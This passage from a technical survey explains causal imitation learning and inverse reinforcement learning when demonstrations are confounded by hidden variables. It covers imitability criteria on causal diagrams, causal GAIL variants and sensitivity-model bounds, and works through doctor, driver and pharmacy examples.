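Many machine-learning methods avoid wide bounds on the reward by modeling the chooser's information explicitly, usually with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the demonstrator receives observations rather than seeing the true state, uses them to update a belief about the state, and acts on that belief. The learner searches for a reward that would make such a demonstrator behave as recorded. Some methods also infer the demonstrator's beliefs.

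Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, classify these methods by what they allow for, such as hidden states or a demonstrator with a mistaken idea of how the world works. They find that nearly all earlier work assumes an ideal or nearly ideal demonstrator. Their framework separates how someone turns observations into beliefs from how they turn beliefs into actions, and allows for flaws in either. It can describe a doctor who overreacts to a test result as well as one who dislikes overtreatment.

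But this framework assumes that the record contains everything the demonstrator observed and that only the resulting beliefs are hidden. That assumption fails when the demonstrator has privileged information, so the learner has to model the missing observations, for instance by assuming that the doctors had a test with certain error rates. The range can shrink a great deal if that model is right, as it did with the four test results, but a wrong model can produce a narrow range that excludes the true reward.

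A further difficulty in inferring beliefs and rewards together is that different combinations can fit the data from one group of patients equally well. Suppose 25% of a group are sick and doctors treat half the group. Under the softmax rule, the doctors must be indifferent between treating and not treating. If their beliefs are accurate, c/b is 1/3. If they believe the odds of disease are double the true odds, they put the risk at 40%, and c/b is 2/3.

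Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with what behavior can reveal in a problem with 10 states and 3 actions. A complete description of behavior consists of 20 independent numbers, but by their count the rewards, the beliefs about what each action leads to, and the discount factor together have 321. Researchers most often fill this gap by assuming rational expectations, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

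Sometimes the analyst can instead assume the reward and infer the chooser's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers inferred what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could do this because they restricted the form the beliefs could take and could reasonably assume that a server wants to win, whereas few doctors or judges have such a simple goal.

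Manski proposes asking people what they expect. Since the early 1990s, surveys have increasingly asked for numerical probabilities of events such as losing a job. A hospital could likewise ask doctors for the chance of disease before each decision. If they treat whenever they put that chance above 40%, c/b is 2/3, even if their estimates are badly wrong, because they acted on those estimates. People may not have exact probabilities in mind, so Manski suggests letting them give ranges. If a doctor could only place the threshold between 30% and 50%, c/b would still be narrowed to between 0.43 and 1.

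## Deciding from a causal diagram whether imitation can work

A learner that only has to perform as well as the demonstrator doesn't need to know the reward, so it avoids the wide ranges described in the previous section. It still needs some assurance that a policy based on the recorded variables will get as much reward as the demonstrator did. Zhang and colleagues show how to check this on a causal diagram before any training.

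### A perfect copy that earns half

In their tail-light example, every variable is 0 or 1. Z is what the drone records about the cars, L is the tail light, X is the driver's action and Y is the reward. Z and an unrecorded variable U are independent coin flips. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1:

L = Z ⊕ U

X = Z ⊕ ¬L

Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

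Substituting the first line into the other two gives X = ¬U and Y = X ⊕ U. The driver, who sees the light, always picks the action that differs from U and gets a reward of 1. But U is independent of Z, so in the drone's record each action appears half the time for each value of Z. A learner that clones P(x | z) perfectly therefore chooses at random and gets an average reward of 0.5. No other rule based on Z would do better, because Z carries no information about U.

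### The check

For a given diagram and a given list of variables that the learner may use, the demonstrator's performance is imitable if the learner can compute from the record a policy π with

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the diagram. Here do(π) means replacing the demonstrator's choices with those of π. The definition covers every such model because the diagram shows only which variables affect which, while the functions behind the arrows (the exclusive-ors above) are unknown. The reward itself can be missing from the record.

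As the first section explained, cloning works when the learner sees every input to the action and no unrecorded cause links the action to anything else. Zhang and colleagues' second theorem covers learners that lack some of the inputs. It says that performance is imitable if and only if some set of usable variables meets the π-backdoor criterion, and that the learner should then clone the action from that set alone. The check has four steps:

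1. Draw the diagram, including the unrecorded causes.
2. Delete the arrows that leave the action.
3. List the paths that still connect the action to the reward, following arrows in either direction.
4. Look for a set of usable variables, none of them affected by the action, that blocks every one of these paths.

A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a variable on that path, unless the variable is a collider, meaning that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider blocks the path by itself, but including it or any variable it affects in the set removes that block.

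Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) prove in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that the fourth step takes only one test instead of a long search. If any set works, so does the set of all usable variables that directly or indirectly cause the action or the reward.

The tail-light diagram fails. Z and L both affect the action and the reward, so the paths X ← Z → Y and X ← L → Y remain after step 2. Conditioning on Z blocks the first, but no recorded variable blocks the second. If the light affected the reward only through the driver's action, there would be no arrow L → Y, every remaining path would run through Z, and the diagram would pass. The driver's responses to the light would then affect the reward just as random variation in the action would, so the learner could substitute its own random variation.

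A learner can also imitate a demonstrator successfully without sharing the demonstrator's senses. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns that the learner's cameras don't record. If the cameras show the cars in front, behind and to the side, they capture everything that links the horns to the outcome, and the learner can match the driver. Without the side camera, the learner's reward in the paper's example falls from 1 to 0.5.

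The reason that a passing set Z works is short. The reward distributions for the demonstrator and the learner are

P(y) = Σ P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z)

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) π(x | z) P(y | do(x), z)

where both sums run over x and z. The criterion guarantees that P(y | x, z) = P(y | do(x), z), so setting π(x | z) = P(x | z) makes the two lines equal.

For diagrams that fail, the proof builds a model from hidden coin flips that cancel in the demonstrator's reward but not in the learner's, much like the tail-light example. So a failure means that copying goes wrong in at least one model that fits the diagram, but that model may not be the real one. Bareinboim and colleagues add that this half of the theorem applies when the learner may use everything that precedes the action. IRL methods for confounded demonstrations use a related check.

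### More inputs can make imitation worse

Engineers usually give a learner every recorded variable. Zhang and colleagues searched for a model in which this practice does the most damage. Their model, with labels added, describes a driver who brakes whenever a tail light is on. The light is on 62% of the time, and the weather is independently bad 62% of the time. The reward is 1 for braking in good weather or not braking in bad weather, and 0 otherwise. The record omits the light and the weather but includes a car in the left lane, which brakes only when the light is on and the weather is bad.

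The driver ignores the weather, braking 62% of the time in both good and bad weather, and earns an average reward of 0.472. A learner that brakes at random 62% of the time earns the same. A learner that also takes the left-hand car into account finds that the driver always brakes when that car does, and copies this. But the left-hand car brakes only in bad weather, so the learner brakes 76% of the time in bad weather and 38% in good weather. Its reward falls to 0.292.

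The left-hand car is a collider between the light and the weather. Using it opens a previously closed path from the action to the reward through the light, the car and the weather.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with real car speeds from German highways and an invented reward. They compared the learner's and the driver's reward distributions using the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The distance was 0.0018 for a learner that used only the speed of the car in front and 0.2937 for one that also used the left-hand car. Because the researchers designed the reward to produce this failure, the experiment shows how severe the failure can be but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

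### Knowing the effects without matching the performance

It may seem that a learner able to calculate the effect of every action could also match the demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample, which is easier to follow as a story about a pharmacy. A doctor can tell which of two drugs suits each patient, but doesn't write down how. Half the patients need each drug. The doctor prescribes the right one (X), the pharmacist dispenses a drug (W), and the patient recovers (Y) only if W is the right drug. Suppose the pharmacist makes a mistake 1% of the time. (The original example has no mistakes, but the formula below needs every combination of X and W to occur sometimes.)

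The dispensing errors make the effects identifiable, through what is called the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′)

The first factor is the effect of the prescription on the drug dispensed. The inner sum is the effect of the drug on recovery, averaged over the prescriptions that the doctor wrote. The formula gives a recovery rate of 50% for prescribing either drug to everyone. The doctor achieves 99%, but a policy that can't distinguish between the patients achieves at most 50%.

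If the action affects W, W affects the reward, and there are no hidden common causes, a learner can reproduce the demonstrator's rewards by choosing each action as often as the demonstrator did. This works even if nobody recorded the reward, in which case the data can't show how much reward any policy would get.

### When the numbers rescue a failed diagram

A diagram that fails the check can still allow imitation once the learner looks at the actual frequencies. Zhang and colleagues keep the arrows of the pharmacy example but change the functions:

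X = U₁ ⊕ U₂

W = X ⊕ U₃

Y = W ⊕ U₂

The three hidden variables are independent. U₁ and U₂ each equal 1 with probability 0.9, and U₃ equals 1 with probability 0.1. The demonstrator's average reward is 0.82. The front-door formula gives an average reward of 0.82 under do(X = 0) and 0.18 under do(X = 1), so a learner that always chooses X = 0 matches the demonstrator. A clone would choose X = 1 in 18% of cases, as the demonstrator does, and get an average reward of only 0.70.

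If U₁ were 1 in only 70% of cases, the demonstrator would average 0.66, and the learner could match that by choosing 0 three quarters of the time. With two actions and a reward of 0 or 1, such a mixture exists whenever the demonstrator's average lies between the two actions' averages. In the pharmacy it doesn't, since 99% is above 50%.

The same idea can work when the record omits the reward but includes a surrogate, a variable S that carries all of the action's influence on the reward. Jamshidi and colleagues use sales as a surrogate for profit. If the learner's policy produces the same distribution of sales as the demonstrator's, it also produces the same distribution of profit, so the learner doesn't need to know how profit depends on sales.

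Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, IMITATE, automates the search:

1. Choose a set of inputs for the policy such that its effect on the reward would be identifiable if someone had recorded the reward.
2. Find a surrogate S with no unnecessary variables.
3. Check that P(s | do(π)) is identifiable for policies with these inputs.
4. Solve P(s | do(π)) = P(s) for π. If there is no solution, try another surrogate or another set of inputs.

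Step 1 sometimes requires the policy to ignore a recorded variable. In one of the paper's diagrams, a policy's effects are identifiable only when it ignores a certain collider. Any policy the algorithm returns is guaranteed to match the demonstrator, but a failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

About half of 100,000 randomly drawn models with the pharmacy's arrows and a surrogate in place of the reward had a solution. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues replaced W with pictures of handwritten zeros and ones. Exact formulas are impractical for images, so they trained neural networks, constrained by the diagram, to reproduce the recorded data, and then searched for a policy inside that model. This is valid because every model that fits both the diagram and the data gives the same value for an identifiable effect. The L1 distance between the policy's rewards and the demonstrator's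 was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for cloning. They ran this experiment 16 times and discarded three runs in which training collapsed.

### Several actions in a row

When a learner makes several decisions, a later one can make up for an earlier one. Kumor and colleagues give a diagram with this property, which can be illustrated with a hospital example. A doctor learns from conversation where a patient has traveled, infers which of two equally common infections the patient has, and prescribes the matching drug. The chart lists the drug but not the travel. On the second day, the doctor continues the drug on the chart. By then a lab result has identified the infection, but the doctor doesn't need it. The patient recovers if the second day's drug matches the infection.

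The learner doesn't know about the travel, so its first prescription is a guess. If it clones the second decision from the chart, which the doctor used, it continues the prescription it guessed and half the patients recover. All of them recover if it instead clones that decision from the lab result, which the doctor never read.

Kumor and colleagues' sequential π-backdoor criterion finds such solutions by working backward from the last action. For each action, the analyst redraws the diagram so that all later actions follow the learner's policy. The action passes if some set of variables available at that moment meets the ordinary criterion in the new diagram, or if the action no longer affects the reward. In the hospital example, the second prescription passes because the lab result is available by then, and the first passes because it no longer affects the reward. If the lab result arrived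 only after the second prescription, no policy could match the doctor.

They prove that performance is imitable if and only if every action passes, and they give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs in time polynomial in the size of the diagram. An older sequential backdoor criterion, designed to identify causal effects, can't safely replace this test. One of their examples satisfies the older criterion, but the demonstrator earns 1 and no learner can earn more than 0.5.

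Kumor and colleagues compared ways of choosing a clone's inputs by sampling 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. The table gives the average gap between the demonstrator's reward and the clone's.

| Diagram | Inputs chosen by the criterion | Recorded inputs that the demonstrator used | All recorded variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recorded variable is misleading | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
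| The learner needs a variable that the demonstrator did not use | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| A later action can make up for an earlier one | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| Not imitable | None exist | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Gaps of about 0.04% are sampling error. Both usual rules, using the variables the demonstrator used and using every available variable, fail on some diagrams. But even the largest average gap is under 0.3%, probably because hidden causes rarely align as exactly in random models as they do in the exclusive-or examples. A team whose diagram fails the check should expect to lose some reward, but not necessarily half of it.

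### Arrows that disappear in some situations

A demonstrator may only sometimes use a fact that is hidden from the learner. In an example from Jamshidi and colleagues, drivers choose their speed partly by the speed limit, which the record omits, but in heavy traffic they can't drive fast enough for the limit to matter. The arrow from the speed limit to the action then disappears from the causal diagram, so a learner can safely copy drivers in heavy traffic, though not on an open road.

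The learner can match the demonstrator overall only if the diagram for each situation passes the test separately. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient if the variables that define the situations, such as traffic, are affected only by one another. The learner then uses a different set of inputs in each situation. They also prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every large diagram.

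Such knowledge can also make a surrogate usable. In another of their examples, hidden demand affects both a company's prices and its sales, but in a recession the company ignores demand when setting prices. Data from recessions therefore show how prices affect sales. This assumes that prices affect sales in the same way in good times and bad, which is implausible for a real recession. In a simulation of a more general version, the average reward was 1.367 for the demonstrator, 1.358 for their method, and 1.194 and 1.193 for two clones. The clones had estimated the demonstrator's action frequencies almost perfectly, so more data would not have helped.

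### Where the diagram comes from

All of these guarantees depend on the diagram being right. In the tail-light case, the diagram that fails and the one that passes differ only in an arrow from the light to the reward. The drone records neither the light nor the reward, so both diagrams fit any possible footage equally well. An engineer who wrongly leaves the arrow out will be able to prove that cloning works, even though the resulting car will drive badly.

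Kumor and colleagues list the need for a causal diagram as a limitation but call it a "fundamental requirement" for any agent that acts in an environment with hidden variables. Bareinboim and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning already implicitly assumes a causal model. For example, someone who clones the demonstrator's behavior from all the recorded variables without drawing a diagram assumes that those variables block every path between the action and the reward.

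This reply is right that refusing to draw a diagram doesn't avoid the assumption. But it doesn't help an engineer decide whether the arrow belongs in the diagram, and a formal proof may make people more confident than the diagram justifies.

Including an arrow that doesn't exist is safer than omitting one that does, because adding an arrow can open new paths but never blocks an old one. A set that passes on a diagram with extra arrows still passes when those arrows are removed. A cautious analyst should therefore draw every arrow that nobody can rule out. Many diagrams drawn this way will fail, since one hidden cause that directly affects both the action and the reward makes any of them fail. The open path then shows what to record next. For the highway data, a camera that captures tail lights would close it.

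## Inverse reinforcement learning from confounded demonstrations

A clone that passes the checks in the previous section performs only as well as the demonstrator, because it repeats the demonstrator's mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning can do better, because the learner plans with an inferred reward instead of copying choices. But planning requires predicting the results of policies the demonstrator never followed, and confounding can distort those predictions even when cloning would be safe.

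### A game between a reward and a policy

One common form of IRL is a two-player game. One player picks a reward from a family of candidates, choosing whichever puts the demonstrator furthest ahead of the learner. The other player picks a policy that makes this lead as small as possible:

ν* = min_π max_r ( E[r] − E_π[r] )

Here E[r] is the demonstrator's average reward and E_π[r] is the learner's. If ν* is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator under every candidate reward. The true reward is assumed to be one of the candidates, so the learner doesn't need to know which one it is.

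Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a driver who keeps a safe distance 90% of the time and earns a reward α each time. A learner that keeps a safe distance with probability p earns α(0.9 − p) less than the driver on average. If α is known to be positive, the learner sets p = 1 and beats the driver by 0.1α. If α could also be negative, the only choice guaranteed not to do worse than the driver is p = 0.9, which simply copies the driver's behavior. So the learner can beat the demonstrator only if the demonstrator makes mistakes and the learner knows something about the reward from a source other than the demonstrations.

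Confounding can make the game give a false guarantee. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a driver who hears a car horn, U₁. The horn and the wind, U₂, are independent coin flips that both affect Z, the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. A drone records Z and the driver's action X, but not the horn or the wind:

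Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂

X = U₁

Y = ¬X ⊕ Z ⊕ U₂

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives Y = 1, so the driver always gets the full reward. The average reward given any values of X and Z is therefore 1, and a learner that mistakes this for the effect of its own actions will consider only constant rewards. Under a constant reward all policies are equally good, so the game returns ν* = 0 whichever policy the learner picks.

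When the learner sets the action itself, the reward depends on the wind, and Z carries no information about the wind. Every policy based on Z therefore earns 0.5. The learner couldn't have found a better policy, but the gap should have been 0.5 instead of zero. An engineer who trusted the result would put the car on the road believing it drove as well as the human.

### Inputs that make the game valid

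The mistake is to use E[Y | x, z] in place of E[Y | do(x), z]. Ruan and colleagues avoid it by restricting which variables the policy may use. They call the list of inputs for each action a scope. The analyst starts with a scope that satisfies the sequential π-backdoor criterion, the test for safe cloning from the previous section, and then removes inputs for as long as the criterion still holds. When nothing more can go, the scope is minimal, and for every policy π that uses it

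E[Y | do(π)] = Σ E[Y | x, z] ρ_π(x, z)

ρ_π(x, z) = Π_i P(z_i | x_<i, z_<i) π_i(x_i | z_i)

Here x and z are whole sequences of actions and inputs, excluding actions that no longer affect the reward, and x_<i and z_<i are the parts before step i. The occupancy measure ρ_π gives the probability of each sequence under π. The first factor in the product comes from the record, and the learner chooses the second. Only the reward is unknown, so the learner can then use ordinary IRL.

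Removing inputs matters because an input can be safe for cloning but not for planning. In one of the paper's diagrams, the learner acts twice, after seeing Z₁ and then Z₂, and hidden causes create the path X₂ ↔ Z₂ ↔ Z₁ ↔ Y between the second action, X₂, and the reward, Y. Cloning the first action from Z₁ is safe. But to evaluate a policy that responds to Z₁ differently from the demonstrator, the learner would have to condition on both Z₁ and Z₂, which opens the path because both are colliders. If the first action ignores Z₁, the path stays closed and the formula holds.

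Two existing algorithms can then solve the game. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a multiplicative-weights algorithm called MWAL alternates between raising the weights of features on which the learner does worse than the demonstrator and finding the best policy for the new weights. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) handles more complicated rewards. It trains a neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's, and trains the learner to make them harder to distinguish.

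The method also covers any scope for which the effect of each policy would be identifiable if someone had recorded the reward. This includes the pharmacy example from the previous section, where the doctor prescribes x and the pharmacist dispenses w:

ρ_π(x, w) = P(x) Σ_x′ P(w | x′) π(x′)

If the candidates include the true reward, the gap is at least 0.49, which is the doctor's lead over any policy that can't tell the patients apart. The learner correctly finds that it can't replace the doctor.

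### How well causal IRL performs

Ruan and colleagues ran eight tests, each repeated 100 times. The table shows the average reward in five of them.

| Test | Demonstrator | Behavior cloning | Ordinary IRL | Causal cloning | Causal IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Highway, with a hint about the reward | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Pharmacy-type diagram | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
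| Pharmacy-type diagram with images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Driving simulation with many steps | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The two highway tests use the same recorded speeds and the same invented reward. The learner can match the demonstrator by choosing the right inputs. To do better, it also needs the hint that the expected reward either only rises or only falls as each car's speed increases. With this hint, causal IRL reaches 0.62, the most that any rule based on the speed of the car in front could earn. The researchers knew the hint was true because they had designed the reward, and a false hint could make the learner worse than the demonstrator.

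Causal GAIL also struggles with long tasks. Tagor and colleagues tested it on the ant-shaped robot from the first section. In a medium-sized maze, the robot reached the goal 74% of the time, compared with 88% for the demonstrator. In a large maze, it succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 56% for the demonstrator. Because GAIL learns from its own attempts and rarely reaches the far end of a large maze, the discriminator gives it little feedback about what to do there.

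Two other algorithms performed better once Tagor and colleagues gave them causally chosen inputs. SQIL, which assigns a reward of 1 to every step the demonstrator took and 0 to every step of the learner's own, succeeded in 45% of attempts at the large maze. IQ-Learn, which fits action values directly and derives a reward from them, succeeded in 59%. To limit the number of inputs, the researchers used only the last few time steps. They prove that this is valid if the influence of hidden causes reaches back only a limited number of steps and the causal structure stays the same throughout. However, the maze fails the full criterion because the learner can't see which way the robot faces, so the theory doesn't guarantee these success rates.

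Until the researchers changed the wind, the methods that ignored confounding scored about as well as their causal versions, and sometimes better.

### Bounds when no choice of inputs works

If a hidden cause directly affects both the action and the reward, no scope passes the test. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study what a learner can still guarantee in a Markov decision process (MDP), where the reward and the next state depend only on the current state, the action and fresh randomness at each step. The demonstrator sees part of that randomness before acting, but the learner doesn't.

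Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. In state s, the demonstrator chose action x in a share P(x | s) of cases, with an average reward of r̃(s, x). In the remaining cases the demonstrator did something else, so nobody knows what x would have earned, except that it would have been between 0 and 1. Averaging over both groups gives

r̃(s, x) P(x | s) ≤ R(s, x) ≤ r̃(s, x) P(x | s) + 1 − P(x | s)

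where R(s, x) is the average reward if someone sets x in every case. This is the no-assumption bound, which goes back to Manski. Its width is the share of cases in which the demonstrator chose something else.

For treatment 1 at the clinic in the first section, the lower limit is 0.375 × 0.8, or 30%, and the upper limit is 50%. The true rate equals the lower limit.

The same reasoning applies to the next state s′. If T̃(s, x, s′) is how often s′ followed x in the record, the probability of reaching s′ when someone sets x lies between T̃(s, x, s′) P(x | s) and that product plus 1 − P(x | s). For example, if a driver brakes in 60% of cases and the gap then widens 90% of the time, braking in every case would widen it between 54% and 94% of the time. The sensitivity models in the next section narrow such ranges by limiting how strongly hidden facts can affect the choice.

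### Why no policy is safe in general

Ruan and colleagues prove that when hidden causes may affect both rewards and transitions, no policy is guaranteed to match the demonstrator. The one-step case follows directly from the lower bound. Suppose that whenever the demonstrator chose one action, every other action would have earned nothing. The record can't contradict this, because it never shows what the other actions would have earned. Then R(s, x) = r̃(s, x) P(x | s), and the average rewards in state s are

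demonstrator: Σ_x P(x | s) r̃(s, x)

learner: Σ_x π(x | s) P(x | s) r̃(s, x)

The learner's sum has the same terms as the demonstrator's, each multiplied by π(x | s). These probabilities add up to 1, so at most one of them can equal 1. If at least two actions have positive terms, the learner earns less than the demonstrator.

The theorem requires every combination of state, action, reward and next state to occur sometimes. The clinic violates this condition because nobody there recovered on treatment 0. The demonstrator's sum has only one positive term, and a learner that gives everyone treatment 1 is sure to match the physicians' 30%.

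When there are several steps, the proof works backward from the last. In the worst case, the learner earns nothing whenever the demonstrator would have acted differently, and it moves to the least valuable next state. Ruan and colleagues sampled 1,000 small MDPs, and the learners did worse than the demonstrator in all of them. But the example they print gives only the frequencies in the record, and many different MDPs could produce those frequencies. So the shortfalls seem to describe the worst case for each record, not how much a learner would typically lose.

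### When only the reward is confounded

The prospects improve if hidden causes affect only rewards or only transitions. When they affect only rewards, the learner can predict which states a policy will visit and needs the worst case only for the rewards:

ν* = min_π max_r̃ Σ r̃(s, x) P(x | s) [ρ(s) − π(x | s) ρ_π(s)]

ρ(s) and ρ_π(s) are the discounted numbers of visits to state s by the demonstrator and the learner. If ν* is zero or less, the learner is sure to match the demonstrator. The algorithm, CAIL-R, is a version of GAIL that multiplies the learner's score for each action by P(x | s). An action that the demonstrator rarely took in a state gets little weight there, because the demonstrations provide little evidence about the reward it would usually bring.

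This guarantee can't apply to a one-step problem with positive rewards. The learner can't influence the starting state, so ρ_π = ρ, and each term becomes r̃(s, x) P(x | s) ρ(s) [1 − π(x | s)]. No term is negative, and they can't all be zero because the learner can't choose two actions with probability 1 in the same state. The learner can close the gap only by reaching better states more often than the demonstrator did.

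An example from the paper's appendix shows how this can work. There are two states, and almost all the reward comes from a single action in the first. By always taking that action, the learner is guaranteed 0.5002 per visit, compared with the demonstrator's 0.5004. In the second state, the demonstrator mixes two actions and returns to the first state 58% of the time, while the better action alone leads back 68% of the time. A learner that always takes the better action spends about 57% of its time in the first state in the long run, compared with 53% for the demonstrator. It is therefore guaranteed about 0.284 per step, compared with the demonstrator's 0.264.

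But the learner has to know which state gives the reward. If the candidate rewards include one that is the same everywhere, the demonstrator gets all of it at every step, while the learner is guaranteed only a fraction P(x | s) of it, so the gap is positive for every policy. CAIL-R's discriminator is a neural network that can represent such a reward, so the algorithm doesn't provide the guarantee without further restrictions. With two actions, exactly matching the weighted visits would require the learner to visit every state twice as often as the demonstrator, which is impossible in the same number of steps.

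CAIL-R can still be a useful heuristic. In a driving simulation, the learner saw the speeds of two cars and the distance between them, but not whether the road was slippery. CAIL-R consistently earned more reward than GAIL and behavior cloning. On a real road, though, slipperiness would also affect how quickly the car slows down, and it would last for many steps. Either would violate the theorem's assumptions.

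### When only the transitions are confounded

The second algorithm, CAIL-T, is for cases where the rewards are unconfounded but hidden causes affect the next state. It assumes the worst transitions that the bounds allow. Every next state gets its minimum probability, and the least valuable one also gets the remaining probability. Suppose that the next state is worth either 0.8 or 0.2, that the demonstrator chose an action half the time, and that the better state followed in 80% of those cases. CAIL-T gives the better state a probability of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6, which lowers the expected value of the next state from 0.68 to 0.44. The learner then trains against a discriminator, as in GAIL, but on simulated experience with these pessimistic transitions.

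The guarantee again requires a gap of zero or less. Here, the minimum probability of a good next state is never higher than the demonstrator's own chance of reaching it, so the learner must choose actions with better immediate rewards to be sure of matching the demonstrator.

Ruan and colleagues tested CAIL-T on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The state described the patient's health, including whether a high heart rate had persisted, and the action was whether to give a medication. The record omitted facts such as the patient's socioeconomic status and the caregivers' experience. CAIL-T scored highest, while behavior cloning and ordinary IRL fell short of the clinicians. The results were simulated, and the researchers designed the reward to reflect the doctors' aims, so they don't show that real patients would do better.

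### A policy without the demonstrator's reward

None of these methods recovers what the demonstrator wanted. The game returns the candidate reward that makes the learner look worst, which need not be the most likely one. In the safe-distance example, every positive α leads to the same policy, so the method doesn't reveal how much the driver cares about distance. In GAIL, if the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, the optimal discriminator outputs one half for every action. Read as a reward, this would mean that the demonstrator had no preferences. A hospital that wants to know how its clinicians weigh overtreatment against undertreatment still needs the inequalities on their choices, or has to ask them.

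## Bounding the value of a policy learned from logged decisions

The bounds in the previous section had to cover the worst possible reward because nobody had recorded how well the demonstrator's actions turned out. Hospitals and online shops often record outcomes, but not why someone chose each action. With such a log, a learner can estimate how well a new policy would do without inferring what the demonstrator wanted. Confounding still rules out an exact estimate, but the range of possible values can be fairly narrow if hidden facts had only a limited influence on the choices.

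### Limiting the influence of hidden facts

The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed a way to state such a limit in 2006, now known as the marginal sensitivity model. It compares the odds of an action given everything the decision-maker knew with the odds given the record alone:

1/Γ ≤ [π(a | s, u) / (1 − π(a | s, u))] / [P(a | s) / (1 − P(a | s))] ≤ Γ

The sensitivity parameter Γ is the largest factor by which unrecorded facts may change the odds that someone chose an action. If Γ = 1, unrecorded facts had no influence on the choices, so there is no confounding. As Γ grows without limit, the restriction disappears, leaving only the no-assumption bound from the previous section.

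Suppose a log covers many patients whose records are identical. Clinicians chose action 1 for 40% of them, and it succeeded 70% of the time. They chose action 0 for the other 60%, and it succeeded 60% of the time. The average odds of action 1 were 2 to 3. With Γ = 2, the odds for any one patient were between 1 to 3 and 4 to 3, or a probability between 25% and 57%.

To evaluate a policy of always choosing action 1, the learner must know how action 1 would have worked for the patients who got action 0. Bayes' rule limits how much these patients can differ from those who got action 1. If hidden facts changed the odds of getting action 1 by at most a factor of Γ, then the share of any kind of patient in one group is at most Γ times its share in the other, including patients for whom action 1 would fail and those for whom it would succeed.

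Action 1 failed for 30% of the patients who got it. At Γ = 2, it would therefore have failed for between 15% and 60% of the others, so the success rate of always choosing it is

lowest: 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.52

highest: 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.79

Action 0 failed for 40% of its patients, so it would have failed for at least 20% of those who got action 1. It succeeded for 60% of its patients, so it would have succeeded for at least 30% of the others. Always choosing action 0 then gives

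lowest: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.48

highest: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.68

The no-assumption bound runs from 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28 to 0.28 + 0.6 = 0.88 for action 1, and from 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.4 = 0.76 for action 0.

| Γ | Always choosing action 1 | Always choosing action 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4/3 | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.52 to 0.79 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.41 to 0.73 |
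| No limit | 0.28 to 0.88 | 0.36 to 0.76 |

The extremes are possible. For example, a hospital would produce exactly the log above if action 1 worked for 52% of all patients and clinicians gave it to about 54% of those patients and 25% of the rest.

The two ranges first touch at Γ = 4/3, the ratio of the two failure rates, 40% and 30%. For small Γ, the lower limit for action 1 is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.3Γ), or 0.88 − 0.18Γ. The upper limit for action 0 is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.4/Γ), or 0.76 − 0.16/Γ. Both equal 0.64 when Γ is 4/3. At that value, hidden facts can move the chance of action 1 from 40% to as low as 33% or as high as 47%. This is enough to put the ranking in doubt, so a ten-point advantage in a log is fairly weak evidence that one treatment is better.

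### Improving on a baseline in the worst case

With many recorded facts, a policy can treat different patients differently, and there are far too many policies to tabulate. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, search for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement over a baseline, such as treating nobody. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate from the log the probability p that a patient with these recorded facts would get the treatment they got.
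2. Work out how much each patient should count. If p were the true probability, the right weight would be 1/p, because patients who were unlikely to get a treatment have to stand in for many others. Since hidden facts also mattered, the weight could be anything from 1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ(1/p − 1).
3. For a candidate policy, find the weights in these ranges that make it look worst against the baseline. Sorting patients by how strongly their outcomes count against the candidate makes this quick, since everyone below a certain cutoff gets the lowest weight and everyone above it the highest.
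4. Adjust the policy so that it does better under those weights, and repeat step 3.
5. If even the best policy found might do worse than the baseline, keep the baseline.

If the chosen Γ is at least as large as the true one, the resulting policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. The algorithm rescales the weights within each treatment group instead of requiring them to average exactly 1, so its ranges are somewhat wider than those above. For action 1 at Γ = 2, it would give a range of 0.51 to 0.84. The title of a later paper, *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), refers to sharp bounds, which are no wider than the data and assumptions require.

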